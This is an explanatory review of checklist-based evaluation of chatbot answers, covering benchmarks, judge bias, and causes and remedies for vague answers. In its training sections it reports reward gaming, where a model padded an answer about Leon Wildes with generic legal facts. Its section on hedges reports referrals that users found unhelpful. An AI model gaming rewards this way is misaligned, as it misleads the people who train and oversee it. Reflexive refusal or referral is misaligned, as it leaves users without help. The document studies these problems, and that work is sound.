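For *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) worked with specialists on checklists for 11 professional tasks, such as summarising court cases and writing clinical notes. The checklist for court cases alone took more than ten hours. For each item, a model extracts what the chatbot and a human expert each wrote, and a judge compares the two. The item counts towards precision if the expert's text contains everything in the chatbot's, and towards recall if the chatbot's text contains everything in the expert's. If the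 expert wrote "The plaintiff sought $2 million in damages" and the chatbot wrote "The plaintiff sought compensation", the item counts towards precision but not recall.

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of medical answers. According to *Introducing HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build its 5,000 conversations. In OpenAI's 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and the newer o3 scored 59.8%. On a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated, they scored 88.7% and 92.8%. The gap may be smaller there because physicians agree most easily on broad points, which weaker models also cover.

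Its successor, HealthBench Professional, appeared in April 2026. GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored highest at launch, with 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. In *EuroExec*, human experts beat every model, but they had written the checklists themselves. A human score therefore depends on whether the person answering knew which points would count, and a physician who answers briefly may lose points for details the asker did not need. Becker's Physician Leadership, in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, adds that about a third of HealthBench Professional's examples came from physicians trying to find weaknesses in the models, and that hard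 conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary answers are incomplete.

GAMUT tests completeness on everyday questions rather than specialist ones. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, describe its 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is and how to prepare it. The checklists have an average of 15 points in three tiers: critical, valuable and background. Some points allow a choice, such as naming at least two of seven suitable dishes, so two good answers do not have to list the same ones. Each tier has its own score:

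tier score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

M is the number of points the answer meets, P the number it partly meets, S the number it omits and C the number it contradicts. In the total, the critical tier has a weight of 0.6, the valuable tier 0.3 and the background tier 0.1.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest total, 58.7%. It omitted 29.2% of the points and contradicted 4.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 had a total of 53.1%. It omitted more points (38.6%) but contradicted fewer (2.6%), so a comparison by errors alone would have put it first. When the researchers named the subject in the question instead of showing a photograph, Gemini's score rose to 73.7%, so part of its shortfall came from difficulty recognising the object.

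| Test | Who wrote the checklists | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| *ResearchRubrics* | People with technical training | 67.7%, Gemini Deep Research |
| *ExpertLongBench* | Specialists, or researchers who adapted specialists' standards | 26.8%, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| HealthBench Professional | Physicians | 59.0, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
| GAMUT | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with revisions by people | 58.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

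These are the highest scores in the original comparisons, and all four tests predate the newest models. The *ExpertLongBench* result is the oldest, from models of 2024 and early 2025. The percentages come from different formulas, so a lower one does not mean the task is harder.

### One question scored two ways

The VPN question shows how precision and checklist coverage can rank the same answers in opposite orders. Both answers are invented.

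Generic: "A VPN encrypts your internet traffic. It hides your IP address from the websites you visit. It also makes public Wi-Fi safer."

An example of a specific answer is "A VPN does not hide your history from people who use the same computer. The browser stores the history there. A private window keeps new visits out of it. You can delete the old entries in the browser, which also removes any files you downloaded."

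The generic answer makes three statements, all true, so its precision is 100%. The specific answer makes five, counting the last sentence as two. One is false, because deleting the history does not remove downloaded files, so its precision is 80%.

The checklist below uses the weights and formula of *ResearchRubrics*.

| Criterion | Weight | Generic | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| A VPN does not hide the history from people who share the computer | 5 | 0 | 5 |
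| The browser stores the history on the computer | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A private window keeps new visits out of it | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The user can delete old entries | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Downloads and bookmarks remain | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Error: deleting the history also deletes downloads | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Total, out of 17 | | 0 (0%) | 12 (71%) |

The generic answer's precision is 20 percentage points higher than the specific answer's, but its coverage is 71 points lower. The false statement lowered the specific answer's score, which would otherwise have been 15/17, or 88%.

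One weakness of the checklist is that an answer could also score 12/17 by meeting every positive criterion except the first, without ever telling the user that the VPN doesn't help. If that point is essential, the grader has to make it a condition for passing.

The other weakness is that a false answer can get the same score as a generic one. "Yes, a VPN hides your history from your family" meets no criterion and scores 0%, because nobody listed that error. GAMUT's formula scores the false answer lower. If the first two points are critical, the false answer contradicts one and omits the other, so its critical score is −2/(1 + 2), or −0.67, and its total is −0.40. The generic answer stays at 0. If the private window and deletion are valuable points and the downloads are background, the specific answer gets 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.80.

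### Agreement among experts and with model judges

There is little direct evidence on whether experts agree more about accuracy or about completeness. In their study of advice on abusive partners, Prakash and colleagues could calculate a kappa for completeness but not for accuracy. Yu and colleagues had only one expert score each answer. Their model judge matched the experts more closely on recall (0.80) than on precision (0.69), perhaps because a checklist sets out in advance what a complete answer needs, which experts would otherwise have to agree on first. Graders in *EuroExec* also agreed more on checklist scores than on general marks.

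Sharma and colleagues compared three model judges with nine people on 303 research reports. They used macro F1, a measure of agreement that weights rare and common verdicts equally and equals 1 when all verdicts match. The judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was either satisfied or not, but 0.53 to 0.57 when "partly satisfied" was also possible. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. However, some of the improvement from removing it is automatic, because merging two verdicts removes every disagreement between them. The higher scores were still 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people.

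The Decoder reported in 2025 that, on the original HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more physician, but its verdicts may still be wrong where physicians disagree.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with experts, because both models can make the same mistakes. In *ExpertLongBench*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed on checklist comparisons with kappas from 0.81 to 0.89.

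### Length and self-preference

Longer answers tend to get higher checklist scores. In *ResearchRubrics*, length and score correlated at 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini's and OpenAI's research agents. This accounts for only 6% to 8% of the variation in scores, and part of the correlation is legitimate because longer reports have room for more of the required points. To separate the effect of length from that of added information, researchers would have to vary the length while keeping the information the same. HealthBench Professional subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The penalty also protects readers, since some survivors of abuse found long, thorough answers overwhelming.

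A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers or those of related models. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues checked for this by having three models grade all the GAMUT answers. The table shows six of the 14 models they tested.

| Model that answered | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: Claude Opus 4.8 | Judge: Qwen3-VL 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 58.7 | 67.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
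| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 31.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7 | 12.6 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 33.6 | 38.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.3 | 16.7 | 22.1 |

Gemini and Claude gave themselves almost exactly the scores they got from each other. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues conclude that no judge favours its own answers, but the Qwen results make this less certain. The Qwen judge scored all 14 models higher than Gemini did, and the differences were largest for the two Qwen models (11.0 and 9.3 points), compared with 4.6 points for GPT-4o and 3.8 for Llama 4 Maverick. Self-preference could explain this, but the Qwen judge could also be overlooking contradictions, since the Qwen models contradicted the checklist more often than any others.

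Changing the judge cannot reveal a bias in the checklist. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the highest score on GAMUT, but it also drafted the checklists, which people then revised. If the drafts favoured facts that Gemini tends to mention, all three judges would have scored its answers higher. Kim and colleagues' security checklists carry the same risk because GPT and Claude models drafted them. *ResearchRubrics* avoids this risk because no model wrote any of its criteria.

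### Checklists that miss the deciding point

Generic answers score well on a generic checklist. Suppose the grader of the two VPN answers had instead used these criteria: explains what a VPN does (5 points), names something a VPN hides (4) and suggests another way to protect privacy (3). The generic answer would meet the first two and score 9/12, or 75%. The specific answer would meet only the last, by advising the user to open a private window, and score 25%. Even a perfectly consistent judge would not fix this, because the fault is in the criteria.

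*RubricBench* (2026) measured how much the quality of a checklist matters when models judge answers. Gemini 3 Flash was right 58.0% of the time with its own checklists and 85.3% of the time with checklists written by people. The difference was greatest for safety. Models were right in only about 25% to 30% of safety cases when they used their own checklists, which left out the point that decided the case. Human checklists, which spelled out when a chatbot should refuse, raised this to over 90%. Some errors remained even with human checklists, partly because the judges sometimes misapplied correct criteria.

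Question-specific checklists also work better than general ones for grading computer code, according to a 2025 study by Pathak and colleagues cited in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). DeCE's criteria are question-specific too, but experts still had to correct some of them. Of the 979 criteria that the model drew from the attorneys' answers, the experts reworded 117 and rejected 7, and they added 20 that were missing. One criterion originally required only that an answer identify that Missouri appellate courts apply the "substantial evidence" standard. The experts added that the courts do so when they uphold a lower court's findings, so an answer also had to state when the standard applies.

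Longer criteria are not necessarily more precise. Agreement between model judges and people rose by about 1 to 4 points when Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, but fell by 15 to 22 points when a model expanded the criteria with extra wording and examples. The researchers suspect the model's additions changed the meaning or emphasis.

### When detail is wrong

A score that only counts details rewards a chatbot for inventing them. It would count the two doubtful fluorine gases that GPT-4o named in the materials study but give no credit for an honest statement that the choice depends on the process.

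*ExpertLongBench* shows that answers can be detailed without being correct. The models wrote something about more than 67% of the checklist items, but the best average F1, which weights precision and recall equally, was only 26.8%. When models summarised companies' reports on environmental and social issues, outputs that covered more items tended to be worse. Ruan and colleagues warn that such text can mislead readers because it looks complete.

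The penalty for errors determines when guessing raises the expected score. Suppose a score adds one point for a correct detail and subtracts two for a wrong one. A detail that is correct with probability p adds p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. Without a penalty, even a wild guess raises the expected score. If precision is the only score, a chatbot whose statements are all true can never gain by adding a detail. Negative criteria like those in *ResearchRubrics* discourage only the errors that the rubric's writers foresaw, so any other invented detail loses no points unless the grader also checks the rest of the answer for truth.

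## Why models give general answers and what makes them specific

A model that loses points for wrong details but not for vagueness can score best by staying general. Scoring is only one possible cause of general answers. The table lists five and separates what researchers have established from what they only suspect. Most of the researchers' evidence concerns wrong answers, so applying it to general answers is often an inference.

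| Proposed cause | Shown | Only suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facts are rare in training text | Models make more errors about rarely mentioned people | Models turn to general statements for this reason |
| A model retreats to a broader statement when it is unsure | Prompts and training can produce this behaviour | Models often do it unprompted |
| Training on human preferences rewards vagueness | The models that stand in for human raters favour vague answers | Chatbots become vaguer as a result |
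| Safety training adds hedges and referrals | Caveats are common, and some users dislike them | Safety training makes the advice itself more general |
| The question lacks the facts that would decide it | Models often guess instead of asking, and the guesses are worse | Missing facts lead to general answers |

### Facts that rarely appear in training text

A language model has more chances to learn a fact that thousands of pages mention than one that appears in a single specialist manual. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on this problem, describes web text as following a steep power law, in which a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. According to *RPDR* (2026), larger models still struggle to memorise the rare facts and tend to confuse them with better-known ones.

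*Anchored Decoding* (2026) tested how the accuracy of model-written biographies varies with how often text mentions the person, from very rarely to very frequently. Its method reduces copyright risk by limiting how far a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, can depart from a much smaller one. The small model did badly with everyone. Loosening the limit raised accuracy quickly for well-known people and slowly for obscure ones, and even without the limit, the large model was much less accurate about rarely mentioned people. Part of the gap may come from the checking, because reference sources probably omit more true details about obscure people.

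Outsiders usually cannot see what data a commercial model was trained on. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions from 22 fields. As a substitute for the models' training data, it measured how often facts appear in a public collection of text. It treats the links between frequency and performance as associations, since each model's training data may differ from that collection.

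Whether a question is specialised is a poor guide to whether it depends on rare facts. *What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) analysed 369,837 questions put to GPT-4o and found that, after accounting for other features of the wording, specialised questions were no more likely than others to produce invented answers. By contrast, five open models in *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) got 57.4% of specialist questions wrong and 34.0% of general ones. But about half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to trick models into repeating misconceptions, so the difference may reflect trick questions more than rare facts.

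A detail's rarity in the training data can explain why a model hasn't learned it. Rarity doesn't explain whether the model will then invent the detail, respond that it lacks the information, or give a more general answer.

### Broader statements when a detail is uncertain

A broader statement is more likely to be true but tells the user less. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure the information in a statement about a person by how many people it fits:

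information = 1 − log(people who fit the statement) / log(all people)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. "Born in London" has a specificity score of 1 − log(20,313)/log(12,352,844), or 0.39, and "born in England" scores 0.28. A statement that fits everyone scores 0.

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to someone having been born in London and a 90% probability to their having been born in England. If a wrong statement scores zero, the expected information from each statement is its score when right times the probability that it is right.

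| Statement | Information | Chance of being right | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in London | 0.39 | 60% | 0.23 |
| Born in England | 0.28 | 90% | 0.25 |
| Is a person | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The middle statement is slightly better here. London would be better if its chance of being correct were above about 65%, and a penalty for errors would raise that threshold. But the measure doesn't account for what was asked. "England" is enough for someone who asks which country a person was born in, while neither place helps someone who asks about the person's job.

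Goren and colleagues applied the idea to long answers from five models. Each model split its answer into single statements and rated its confidence in each one. It then replaced every doubtful statement with the most specific version that met a set level of confidence. When both methods retained the same amount of information, this produced fewer errors than deleting the doubtful statements, by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for other factual questions.

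Whether broadening an answer helps users depends on how good the original was. Model judges compared 100 broadened answers with the originals and found the broadened version more useful in 58 cases and the original in 21. For GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the test, the judges preferred the original 12 times and the broadened version 3 times. In many of these 12 cases, the two versions were about equally correct, so broadening had removed detail without removing errors. A human rater agreed with the judges' majority on 25 of the 30 pairs that both assessed.

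A score that accepts broad answers can also make trading precision for accuracy look better than it is. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, had a model answer each question many times, then wrote a statement broad enough to cover several of the answers. If the model gave 2020, 2019 and 2016 as the year of Brexit, for example, the broader statement would cover 2020 and 2019 first because they are close together. A small model using this approach was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult set of factual questions. But the researchers deliberately chose a measure that does not penalise general answers, so the small model probably gained some of its accuracy by being less precise.

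These experiments prompt or train models to give more general answers, which models seem to do less often on their own. The models Srinivas and colleagues tested strongly preferred specific completions. Goren and colleagues report that *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024), which accepts answers at several levels of detail, also found that models tend to be too specific.

In one clear case, a model gave general answers without being told to when it lacked part of the text it needed. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) presents a browser extension in which GPT-4o answers questions about a website's privacy policy. For four websites, the extension fetched only part of the policy. In 13 replies, GPT-4o gave abstract answers based on that part rather than inventing the missing details. This was safer than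 guessing, but the extension did not alert users that it had fetched only part of the policy.

### Training that rewards only true statements

Training experiments provide the strongest evidence that a reward can make answers less specific or less relevant. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer and learns to produce answers that score higher. The model learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers when the score was the share of statements that were true, a measure on which an answer consisting of one true statement gets 100%.

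Rewarding detail as well led to a different problem. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were "not readily available", then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This generic answer scored well because it was detailed and accurate, although it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

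The researchers therefore added a third term to the reward:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

F is the number of true statements and T the number of all statements. R is 1 if a model judge rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and overall quality count, respectively. The logarithm makes each additional true statement worth less than the one before, so going from 1 to 10 adds far more than going from 41 to 50.

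Across six tests, precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and answers contained 23% more true statements. The judge preferred the new answers to the original model's at least half the time, so the gains did not make the answers less helpful overall.

Adding a relevance term to the reward does not always solve the problem. Amatya and colleagues examined a reward with separate terms for factuality and relevance and found that it still rose with the number of true but off-topic statements, because the factuality term outweighed the relevance term. Such statements occurred in about two fifths of the long answers. A developer who uses a combined reward therefore has to check how much each term contributes in practice.

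*Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to follow an instruction about what percentage of its facts must be correct, which gives the user some control over the trade-off between accuracy and detail. The training examples leave out only as many low-confidence details as necessary to reach that percentage, so the model learns to keep the rest. At the same level of accuracy, its answers were at least as informative as those of a model without this training given the same instruction.

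### What raters and reward models prefer

Many chatbots also learn from human preferences. People compare two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model could score vague answers highly because people prefer them, or it could do so even though people do not.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the second explanation in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers into pairs that differed mainly in one feature. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer explained that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer listed better weight, body composition, health and well-being without explaining them.

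The test of vagueness used 100 questions about language technology, a subject in which readers need precise answers. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of human choices, scored pairs of answers. Their preferences differed from the human majority's in more than half of the cases, and they chose the vague answer far more often than people did. Three chatbots used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favoured vague answers more than people did. However, the human raters were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were studying, so ordinary users might have tolerated vagueness more.

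Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people penalise vague statements less during training because they are harder to prove false. To correct the bias, they retrained the reward models with extra pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately vague. The retrained models conflicted with human choices on vagueness less often, by 22.8 percentage points, and their results on a general test of reward models barely changed. The same method slightly increased conflicts over flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so how much the bias contributes to vague chatbot answers is still unknown.

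Raters also tend to choose longer answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which covers clinical questions, the winning answers were systematically longer, and the models raters preferred tended to score worse on the criteria most important for safety. This bias varies in strength. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for length and concluded that length alone could not separate chosen answers from rejected ones. A long answer can be specific or padded, so a preference for length is not the same as a preference for generic content.

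### When raters disagree about correctness

Human ratings are a weak training signal if raters cannot agree on what is correct. *Medical Misinformation in AI-Assisted Self-Diagnosis* (Zada, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 94 questions from a US medical licensing examination, without the multiple-choice options. Three medical experts and three non-experts compared each answer with the official one and labelled it correct, partially correct, incorrect or ambiguous. All six chose the same label for only 32 answers (34%).

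All six raters agreed on 32 answers (34%), which the paper's abstract describes as agreement between experts and non-experts. But much of the disagreement was within each group. The three experts agreed with one another on 46 answers (49%) and the three non-experts on 52 (55%). Both groups were unanimous only on the 32 answers where all six raters agreed, so there was no answer that all the experts labelled one way and all the non-experts another.

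Unanimity among six people is also a demanding standard. If the raters had assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did, all six would have agreed on only about 1% of the answers. The result still matters for training, because a reward model that learns from one person's label will often learn something that an equally qualified person would dispute. It does not show that either group preferred general answers, since the raters judged correctness rather than preference.

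### Hedges and referrals

Developers train chatbots to avoid giving harmful advice, and a warning or a referral to a professional is an easy way to do so. Some users find this leaves them without help. *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiences that 270 regular users of ChatGPT for emotional support described in April 2024. Many of those who criticised ChatGPT said its answers were too generic for their situation. One participant wrote, "Not helpful at all, only told me to visit a doctor."

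Such complaints came from a largely satisfied group. Of the 270 respondents, 99 rated ChatGPT as very helpful, 97 as helpful, 69 as a little helpful and one as not helpful at all. But the survey excluded people who had used it for this purpose only once or twice, so it probably missed many who had tried it and given up. Luo and colleagues attribute the referrals partly to built-in safety rules for subjects such as suicide, but a survey cannot establish what produced a particular reply.

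Newer models still add caveats to most answers on safety. Sadi and colleagues asked five open models 50 harmless questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, and varied who seemed to be asking. Claiming expertise did not reliably remove the caveats, which appeared in 90.8% of answers when the user gave no identity, 94.4% when the user claimed to be a physician and 89.6% when the user claimed to be a pharmacology researcher. But a caveat doesn't make an answer general, and a good answer to the bleach question has to include a warning.

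Other evidence suggests that models are not cautious enough when caution matters. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, models made many more errors on longer clinical cases but rarely declined to answer or referred a case to someone else, whatever its length. The chatbots that advised survivors of abuse also left out many necessary warnings. The proposed cause needs a direct test. For example, one model could answer the same questions before and after safety training, and experts could grade how specific its answers are.

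### Questions that lack the deciding fact

An incomplete question can have several correct answers, depending on what the user left out. Models are less reliable on such questions. Watson and colleagues used a language model to label 17 features of each question, then had GPT-4o answer up to six paraphrases of it and counted how many answers were wrong. Questions that lacked specificity had 2.38 times the odds of falling into a riskier group. The odds were about two thirds lower for questions that could be answered from the information given.

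The study is large, but it is not an experiment, and vague questions may also be harder in other ways. The questions came from 13 published test sets, although the paper describes them as real-world queries. People who ask a chatbot for advice may leave out different information.

Sadi and colleagues tested the effect of missing information and registered their hypotheses before scoring the answers. They removed the main name or subject from each of 142 factual questions. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models answered both versions, so differences in difficulty between questions could not explain the result.

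| Outcome | Full question | Main detail removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Error rate among the answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |

When a question was missing a detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest. The share of wrong answers did not rise, because the models declined so many of these questions, but the answers they did give were less reliable. In the 469 cases where a model answered a question both with and without the detail, removing it turned 97 correct answers into wrong ones and only 20 wrong answers into correct ones.

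The error rate was highest for incomplete questions on specialist subjects, at 67.2%, compared with 28.9% for complete questions on general subjects. This difference reflects both the missing detail and the greater difficulty of specialist questions. The study found no sign that a missing detail increased errors more on specialist questions than on general ones.

Users could rarely tell that the model was guessing. Wrong answers to incomplete questions included a hedge such as "I think" 27.3% of the time, not detectably more than the 22.3% for complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated the model's assumptions.

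Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the prompt did not include, so nobody could have answered even the full version. Without these questions, the error rate still rose from 34.1% to 48.8%. The study also shows that a high kappa can be misleading. The two raters agreed well on correctness (kappa 0.853), but both had wrongly marked many requests for clarification as errors. A later check corrected 247 labels.

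When facts were missing in this experiment, the models mostly made specific guesses rather than general statements. The format may explain this, since the questions had short answers and the models were instructed to be concise. Requests for advice leave more room for statements that would fit anyone, so missing facts could lead to generic answers there, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

Leaving a detail out of a question does not always make the answer wrong. Zada and colleagues took the 29 examination questions that all six raters agreed GPT-4 had answered correctly, removed one sentence at a time and asked again. All six raters still judged 92 of the 152 new answers (61%) correct. Many of the removed sentences were probably not needed for the diagnosis. In the protein example from the diabetes study, by contrast, one fact about the patient's kidneys would change the advice.

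### How well the remedies work

The most direct ways to make answers more specific are to give the model a specialist source, give it the user's circumstances, let it ask for missing information, or train it on checklists. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested checklist training in *Eat Your Precision*. The studies in the table measured different things, so comparing their figures does not show which method works best.

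| Remedy | Study | Measured effect | Cost or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide the relevant document | Freiberger and colleagues | 8 of 368 replies generic, with no comparison group | 12 replies left out relevant information and 5 contained inventions |
| Restore the missing detail | Sadi and colleagues | Error rate of 39.1% instead of 52.0% | Many answers still wrong |
| State who is asking | Sadi and colleagues | Quality not measured | Answers about 45% longer |
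| Train on checklist coverage alone | Ryu and colleagues | More complete answers | Longer answers with more errors and needless content |
| Train on coverage and precision | Ryu and colleagues | Similar coverage, with fewer errors and less needless content | Depends on a model's judgement of what is necessary |

#### Specialist sources

*RPDR* uses retrieval for questions about rarely mentioned subjects because it lets a model look up a rare fact instead of relying on memory. Retrieval works only if the right text reaches the model. In the privacy study, GPT-4o usually had the whole policy to draw on, and one participant was surprised by "how exact it answered". When the extension passed on only part of a policy, the answers became abstract. In three other cases, the model failed to give step-by-step instructions for changing privacy settings because the extension had passed on plain text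 without the page's structure.

Even the right document can make an answer worse in some respects. Twelve replies copied the policies' reassuring marketing language, which irritated several participants. The study did not include a version of the tool without the policy text, so its results don't show how much the text reduced generic answers. Good sources also don't guarantee good advice, as the results for OpenEvidence in the hypospadias study showed.

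#### The user's circumstances

Context helps most when it contains a fact that decides the question. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, the restored name or subject was usually such a fact. A user's occupation often doesn't decide the question. The same researchers asked 50 harmless medical questions with and without a statement of who was asking. The answers averaged 188 words for anonymous users, 259 for patients and 268 for both physicians and researchers.

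Physicians and patients received answers of almost the same length, so the models seem to have reacted more to whether an identity was given than to the user's level of knowledge. The researchers did not assess whether the extra words were useful. In the smoking study, too, the chatbot mentioned personal details without adjusting the medication.

#### Clarifying questions

Sadi and colleagues recorded whether the models asked for clarification but did not answer, so they could not measure how much asking would have helped. Their figures allow a rough estimate. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. If users had then supplied the missing detail and the models had done as well as on the full questions, correct answers would have risen from 31.8% to about 52% of the total (31.8 + 0.337 × 59.9).

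Asking every time would have raised the figure to 59.9%, the level for full questions. But the models answered 31.8% of the incomplete questions correctly without asking, so asking in those cases would have taken the user's time for little benefit. The estimate also depends on users knowing the missing detail and being willing to provide it. A patient may not know their latest kidney results, and someone in an emergency should not have to answer several questions before learning where to get help.

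#### Training on checklists

Checklist scores can also serve as the reward in training. Ryu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 12,519 medical questions with checklists. When the reward measured only coverage, the answers became more complete but also longer, with more false and unnecessary statements.

The researchers' alternative, called FORK, also rewards precision, which they define more strictly than usual:

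precision = sentences that are both necessary and correct / all sentences

To decide which sentences are necessary, a model judge matches them to the checklist. Each checklist point is worth one credit, and all the sentences that address the point share it equally. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold, so repeating a point three times earns no more than making it once. FORK then combines precision and coverage. With equal weights, the result is the F1 score:

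reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Suppose an answer to the VPN question covers four checklist points in four correct sentences. Its coverage, precision and reward are all 1. A second answer contains the same four sentences plus six true sentences about encryption that address none of the points. Its coverage is still 1, but its precision falls to 4/10 and its reward to 0.57. An answer with only the six encryption sentences gets 0. A reward for coverage alone would give the first two answers the same score, so training would not discourage the extra sentences about encryption.

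GPT-5.4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model.

| Reward used in training | Medical questions from the same collection | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage alone | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Coverage and precision | 68.0% | 74.1% |

Training on coverage alone produced answers that met more of the checklist but that the judge rated worse overall. Training on precision as well kept coverage at a similar level and cut the answers' length by a factor of up to 2.6.

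Language models wrote the checklists for this training, so the experiment does not show what expert checklists would achieve. If a checklist omits the deciding point, FORK could discourage the model from mentioning it, because a sentence that matches no point counts as unnecessary. The model judge is another limitation. Its decisions agreed with those of stronger models fairly well on correctness but only moderately on which sentences were necessary.
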